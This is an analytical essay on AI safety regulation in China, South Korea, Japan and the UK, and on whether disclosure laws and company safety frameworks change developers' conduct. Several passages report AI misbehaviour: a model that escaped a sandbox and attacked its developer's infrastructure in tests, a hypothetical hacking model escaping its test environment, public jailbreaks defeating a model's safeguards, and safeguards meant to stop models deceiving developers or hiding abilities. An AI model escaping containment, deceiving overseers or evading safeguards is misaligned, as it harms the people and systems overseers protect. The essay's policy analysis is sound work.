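China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes chatbots for the general public. The company sends its assessment, its test questions and a test account to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials try the service before the national office decides. China calls this "filing", but it works much like a licence because a company can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing.

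In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks to test for, mostly kinds of forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

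Kestrel, the hypothetical hacking model from earlier, might do well on these tests, because none of the 31 risks is about breaking into computer networks. The committee did ask developers to watch for longer-term dangers, including models that copy themselves or help people make malware or biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers.

The main difference between state approval and disclosure is that a release in China must wait for officials to approve it, while one in California goes ahead if officials do nothing. Chinese officials can also order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But the public learns little more than the service's name and filing number, so outsiders can't judge whether officials tested it well. Officials also use the approval process to enforce political rules, since the Measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values".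 A chatbot may fail because of what it writes about the Communist Party, even if it is safe in every other respect.

The Measures exempt research and internal use if the company doesn't offer the model to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory without filing. Lawyers have found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act.

#### Labelling

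China's main transparency duty concerns AI-generated content. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in each file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement this year to the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has penalised apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. The labels help people recognise fake videos, but they don't show whether the underlying model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

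#### Frontier risks

China's rules on catastrophic risks are much less developed. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better assessment and supervision of AI risks but gives developers no detailed duties. In September the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills. This version is probably guidance without penalties of its own, as the earlier versions were, although Mills describes it as mandatory.

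Some Chinese developers have gone further than these rules seem to require. The state-run Global Times reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) that MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model. In the company's tests, M4 had found serious flaws in widely used software, escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities only to selected research institutions in China. In the same period, DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy that sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. These measures look like Western developers' safety frameworks and have the same weakness, which is that each company sets its own conditions.

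Chinese courts may give developers another reason to be careful. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. A developer that ignored a sandbox escape like M4's would presumably find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

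### South Korea: a broad duty and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires the developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This is recognisably the same duty as the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but Article 32 gives far less detail about how to carry it out.

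The duty applies only to a model that meets three conditions. It must be trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, the same figure as California's, use the most advanced technology available, and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry believed that no model anywhere met all three. The third condition gives a company a reason not to look for dangers, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan identified with duties that depend on what a company finds.

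The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company risks it for three things:

- failing to tell users that a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI (AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare or hiring)
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, if it is a large foreign company
- disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation

The list does not include breaches of Article 32. If Kestrel's developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry would have to investigate and order it to do one, and could fine the developer only if it disobeyed. The Act therefore punishes developers more directly for omitting a notice than for skipping a safety test. The maximum fine would add only about 0.01% to the cost of a $200 million training run. A large developer has better reasons to comply, such as its reputation and its relations with the government.

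The ministry also suspended fines for at least the first year and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries. Such laws regulate AWS, so its approval is weak evidence that the approach makes AI safer.

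The grace period ends in January 2027, but the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked the government to extend it. The federation argues that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria are unsettled, and small companies and startups also say they aren't ready (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). Businesses had already complained in July that they couldn't tell which products counted as high-impact (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). That is a fair reason to delay fines for a hospital or a recruitment firm, but a much weaker one for a frontier developer, which has the staff to ask the ministry and would pay very little if it guessed wrong.

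### Japan: cooperation, and what happened when companies refused

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that is mainly meant to promote the technology. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024) that the expert panel whose work led to the law wanted to regulate only where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Article 16 has the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

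A company that ignores the advice faces no fine under this law. The government can publish its findings, and ministers have indicated that it could name the company in a serious case. This threat should work best on a company that sells to Japanese consumers and worries about its reputation in Japan. It is of little use against a foreign company with few Japanese customers, or one whose reputation is already poor.

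Japan's government has found that voluntary cooperation doesn't always work. A working group in the Cabinet Office wrote in November 2026 that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). It didn't name the companies or the inquiries, so it is hard to know how serious the refusals were. Still, this is some of the best evidence available on voluntary disclosure, because it comes from a government that had preferred to avoid compulsion.

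*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes other criticisms from members of the group. They said Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been violated, so it is unclear whether the government can ask for a report when harm is only likely. They also said Japan's existing laws mostly cover the use of AI, leaving no rules for when companies develop and test models. If Kestrel escaped from its test environment and did no damage, the Japanese government might have no clear basis for asking what had happened.

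#### The planned penalties

The working group's outline would require providers of the most capable AI services to take safety measures and report serious harm. These measures could include making a model refuse questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons and preventing it from breaking into other companies' servers, according to a Kyodo report republished by IT之家 (2026). The duties would apply to foreign providers whose services reach a certain level of use in Japan. A company that builds on someone else's model would generally not have the same duties.

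The outline limits when the government can punish developers. Suppose Kestrel's developer released it in Japan without safeguards. The government would first recommend changes, then order them, and could punish the developer only if it disobeyed the order. In the EU, the Commission could fine the developer for the original failure. Japan's approach is fairer to a company that honestly misunderstood a vague duty, because the order would specify what to do. But a company could release a dangerous model, wait for the order, and then comply and avoid punishment, even if gangs had been using the model in the meantime. The government could punish a failure to report without first issuing an order, so the duty to disclose would be easier to enforce than the duty to make a model safe.

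The companies that advised the group disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's Japanese branch argued that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, which would exclude near misses.

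On 27 November, a government panel presented the outline of a bill that the government wants to finalise soon and submit to parliament, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as ¥100 million (about $628,000) and a year in prison. The Tuoi Tre and Kyodo reports don't include these figures, which could change before parliament votes. Until then, Japan's law relies on advice and publicity.

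### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and tries to defeat their safeguards. The institute has no legal power to demand access to models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give it access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before a model's release.

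Voluntary testing can produce useful results. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases tried. The institutes could report this to Anthropic, but couldn't make it delay the release. The model's abilities were modest by today's standards, so releasing it may well have been reasonable, but Anthropic would have been equally free to release a much more dangerous model.

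A company can also decide when to cooperate. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honouring them. Nobody could take the dispute to a regulator or a court, because the commitments weren't law.

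The best argument for the British approach is that companies may be more open with researchers who can't fine them. The institute has also hired more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety in July 2026. But a company has most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, so the institute could lose access to the models it most needs to see.

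Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Its government repeatedly delayed the legislation and had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

### Licence, law or agreement

A state can get safety information from companies by making it a condition of a licence, requiring it by law or agreeing with them that they will share it. The table shows what this would mean for Kestrel, assuming that its developer wants to sell it in all four countries and that it meets South Korea's three conditions.

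| Country | What the state could learn | What it could do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| China | The developer's assessment and officials' own tests, before release | Refuse the filing, so that the public service can't launch |
| South Korea | The results of the developer's risk management | Order changes, and fine the developer up to 30 million won if it disobeys |
| Japan, current law | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Give advice and publish its findings |
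| Japan, planned law | Reports of serious harm and answers to official requests | Recommend changes, order them, and punish disobedience |
| United Kingdom | The institute's own test results, if the developer gives access | Advise the developer and warn the rest of the government |

A licence gives the state the most power, because the developer has to satisfy officials before it can earn anything. But the outcome then depends heavily on what officials choose to ask. China could keep Kestrel off the market but might still approve it, because its standard tests mostly check for forbidden content. British researchers would probably measure Kestrel's hacking ability much better, but they would need the developer's permission to begin and couldn't stop the release.

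A legal duty falls between the two, and its force depends on the penalty. South Korea can demand a risk assessment, but a developer that expects to earn millions from an early launch could treat the fine as a minor expense. Japan's experience suggests that even a government that prefers cooperation may need legal power to obtain information from companies that refuse to share it.

Countries could combine these strengths by sharing results. Anthropic proposed to the Japanese working group that several countries accept the same model evaluation and report. A finding by British researchers could then support an order in Tokyo or Brussels, although this might make companies less willing to give the researchers access.

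## Do disclosure and self-written safety plans change what developers do?

The new laws have changed what AI developers publish. It is much less clear that they have changed how developers build and release models, and nobody has shown that they have made a catastrophe less likely. This matters most in the American states, where the laws rely largely on disclosure instead of a binding limit on risk.

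Supporters of disclosure expect it to achieve much of what a binding standard would. Published information should let customers, investors and researchers favour safer developers. A written promise should let outsiders catch a company that breaks it. If one company publishes a strong safety plan, its rivals should feel pressure to match it. Officials then don't have to decide what level of safety is enough, which is attractive while nobody knows what a good rule would contain.

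### Who uses the information

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosures about things like mortgages, medical treatment and online contracts usually fail because people don't read them, don't understand them or can't use them to make better decisions. They say lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it looks cheap and offends few people. The politics of the state AI laws fit this account. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

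Their criticism applies convincingly to people choosing a chatbot, who are unlikely to read a safety framework first, but less so to researchers, reporters and business customers, who do read these documents and can explain them to others.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007), but only when two conditions are met. People must be able to use the information when they make a choice, and the company must notice their choices and have a reason to respond. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles meet both conditions. A diner who sees a C in the window can eat somewhere else, and the owner can clean the kitchen to win customers back.

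Catastrophic risk from AI doesn't meet these conditions very well. A security firm that buys Kestrel, the invented hacking model from the earlier examples, wants to know how well the model finds flaws. The firm has little commercial reason to care that a gang might use the same model against a hospital. The hospital cares a great deal, but it isn't a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere.

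Developers seem to disclose more where customers want it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from data sources to how they report security incidents. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A bank that buys a model can insist on knowing what went into it. However, this is only a correlation, and it is based on just 13 companies.

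Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public rankings set only a weak minimum standard.

### A fall in transparency

The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues made several questions harder and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

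Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, although the harder questions may explain some of these drops. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

These results are weak evidence of the laws' effects. Wan and colleagues finished scoring by October 2025, about two months after the EU's duties began and before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. But signing was voluntary, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

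The index also measures only what companies make public, while EU rules direct most safety information to the AI Office. A company's score would therefore fall if it told the regulator more and the public less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticises both voluntary commitments and recent laws for increasingly favouring private disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review behind it covered more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers, and found uneven progress in what providers publish about their models' effects.

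### What happened when fines became possible

The best evidence that a law changed developers' behaviour comes from the public summaries of training content. The duty to publish them applied to new models for a year before the AI Office could enforce it, so researchers can compare that year with the period that followed.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that by mid-September critics were questioning whether the model complied with the AI Act. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the Code, had published no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence, which listed the public internet, business partners, users, human trainers and researchers as sources.

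OpenAI may have had a defence, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. If OpenAI had built GPT-5 from the same initial training run as an earlier product, the Commission would count both as one model, and the summary might not have been due yet. Outsiders cannot tell from the one-sentence description whether OpenAI did this.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four public summaries of training content, none from a leading American developer. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July, respectively.

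New models must account for some of the increase, but its timing is hard to explain without the threat of fines. The duty alone had very little effect. This supports enforcement more than disclosure, and it suggests that how well the American laws work will depend heavily on whether attorneys general are willing to sue.

The summaries were poor. AI Accountability Lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The Commission's template asks providers to list the most heavily scraped websites, but the lab found none that did. Some wording committed the company to almost nothing, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The lab also thought that about 20 models lacked a summary they should have had, and it found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The grades depend on the lab's own reading of the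 Act, but anyone can check whether a summary lists the websites.

Disclosure duties work badly when what a developer discloses can be used as evidence against it, because the developer may then have a financial reason to stay vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a company can rationally accept a penalty for poor disclosure if full disclosure would expose it to a bigger claim under copyright or privacy law. The sums involved make this plausible. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of at most €600 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

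The AI Act has had little visible effect on smaller developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the description pages for models and other material on Hugging Face, and found 1,394 that referred to the Act. In 1,128 of those, the reference was mostly a short statement about who was responsible for complying. Many of the projects probably have no duties under the Act, and a developer can comply without mentioning it, so the low number isn't evidence of widespread violations.

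### Catching a broken promise

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

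OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

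Publication did help here. Because OpenAI had published its framework, an outside group, the Midas Project, was able to compare the company's promise with its product within days of the release, and OpenAI had to defend itself publicly.

But the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could have left out. Nobody had to establish whether releasing GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law secures "disclosure of intent", although catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

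Outsiders also can't catch a company breaking a promise inside its own laboratory. The Hugging Face breach happened six months after SB 53 took effect. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several states complained that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. No one could have discovered that in advance by reading a published framework.

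### Whether rivals copy the best plans

Developers were writing safety frameworks well before any law required them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write one. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for anything resembling the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

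The mapping was published on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, with an explicit caveat that it does not indicate legal compliance. A passage that resembles one of the Code's measures may commit a company to much less than the measure requires. Still, the result makes it difficult to credit the Code when a signatory runs a test that the company had already described in 2024. The Code might matter more by stopping companies from abandoning such tests when they become inconvenient.

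AI companies don't seem to have copied many of each other's best safety practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

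The gap between 18% and 54% is strong evidence that rivals won't copy good plans on their own. The gap was widest for governance, where companies can borrow established methods, so difficult science can't fully explain it. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The low totals partly reflect a benchmark that is demanding for a field as young as AI risk management, but the comparison between companies doesn't depend on the benchmark being realistic.

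The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a later period and grades Mistral, Meta and the other large developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then SB 53 had been in effect for five months, but EU enforcement hadn't begun. The table gives the results for the American and European companies.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
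|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee a good grade. Meta refused to sign and got a better grade than two companies that signed. But the experts relied on public documents and a survey that xAI and Mistral didn't answer, while the Code lets signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and publish only a summary where necessary. Mistral may have a framework that the experts never saw. The specific findings are more useful than the letter grades, because the grades are judgements and the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk.

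One of those findings suggests that the laws may be shaping developers' frameworks. Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though they may have had other reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess, and internal use, which SB 53 covers. Some of the new frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

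The same experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. Some companies made their promises depend on what competitors did. Each company's weaker promise gives the others a reason to weaken theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

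Minimum legal requirements can prevent this kind of retreat, which may be why some developers want them. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, after lobbying against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and OpenAI could have either without having changed its mind about safety.

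### How the plans changed

A company that must follow its published safety plan can still change the plan. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced commitments through 12 revisions. For each meaningful change, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn from the company's announcement or list of changes alone that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

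Readers usually couldn't tell from a company's account what had changed, because 64% of the changes were either left out or described too vaguely. If a vague mention counts as enough, the figure falls to 30%. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI progress. It later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders could have checked whether progress had doubled, but they would find it very hard to prove that the company had misjudged what counts as "substantially".

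Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure overstates the decline because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, slightly more than half of all changes added or strengthened a commitment. But this count treats every commitment as equal, even though losing a promise to stop matters more than gaining ten promises to keep records.

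Zhu also compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few for either difference to mean much. But the figures do weaken the worry that companies would water down their plans because SB 53 had made them binding, since companies were weakening their commitments at least as often before the law took effect.

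xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons for a material modification of its framework. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, and the statute doesn't define "material", but this would be an easy case for California's Attorney General to ask about.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the first coding and, although Zhu settled the disputed cases, no second person coded the changes independently. When other AI models recoded a sample, they agreed closely about which changes were material and less closely about whether the company had announced them. The broad pattern held, but a human check might change the exact percentages.

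Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would serve nearly the same purpose and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes. The EU's Code already requires a changelog stating how and why a framework has changed. The AI Office also receives every update, so it could compare the old and new versions for every signatory without a new law.

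### Better documents and lower risk

A framework can improve without making any model safer. METR warns that it doesn't believe its free template for safety frameworks reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that adopted the template would probably score much better on a checklist, even if its engineers did nothing differently. A framework can also get weaker without any change in safety, since a company might remove a promise on its lawyers' advice but keep the practice.

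The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosure and self-written safety plans change what developers do. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can sometimes check for a watermark but can't inspect a company's servers, so disclosure may have the least effect on some of the most important safeguards.

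Developers' release decisions would be better evidence than their documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 models reached levels that companies judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic later released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5. Safety frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of caution. But Anthropic had a framework long before SB 53 and also had to consider its reputation and the American government, so nobody can tell how much the law contributed.

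A proper test would compare developers covered by the laws with similar ones that weren't. There is no such comparison group at the frontier, because the laws began to apply to nearly all the leading companies within a few months of each other. Those companies' models were also becoming much more capable at the same time. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question either, because a rise in reported break-ins could mean that models had become more dangerous, that companies had become more honest, or both.

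It would take a long time to tell from the number of catastrophes whether the laws work. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the laws cut it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to about 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be likely whether or not the laws worked.

Researchers can instead count frequent events, such as attacks that get past a model's safeguards when the same outside team tests it every year, or a company's departures from its own plan. The laws have only started to produce such records. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, should be the first regular outside checks required by a state on whether large developers follow their frameworks.
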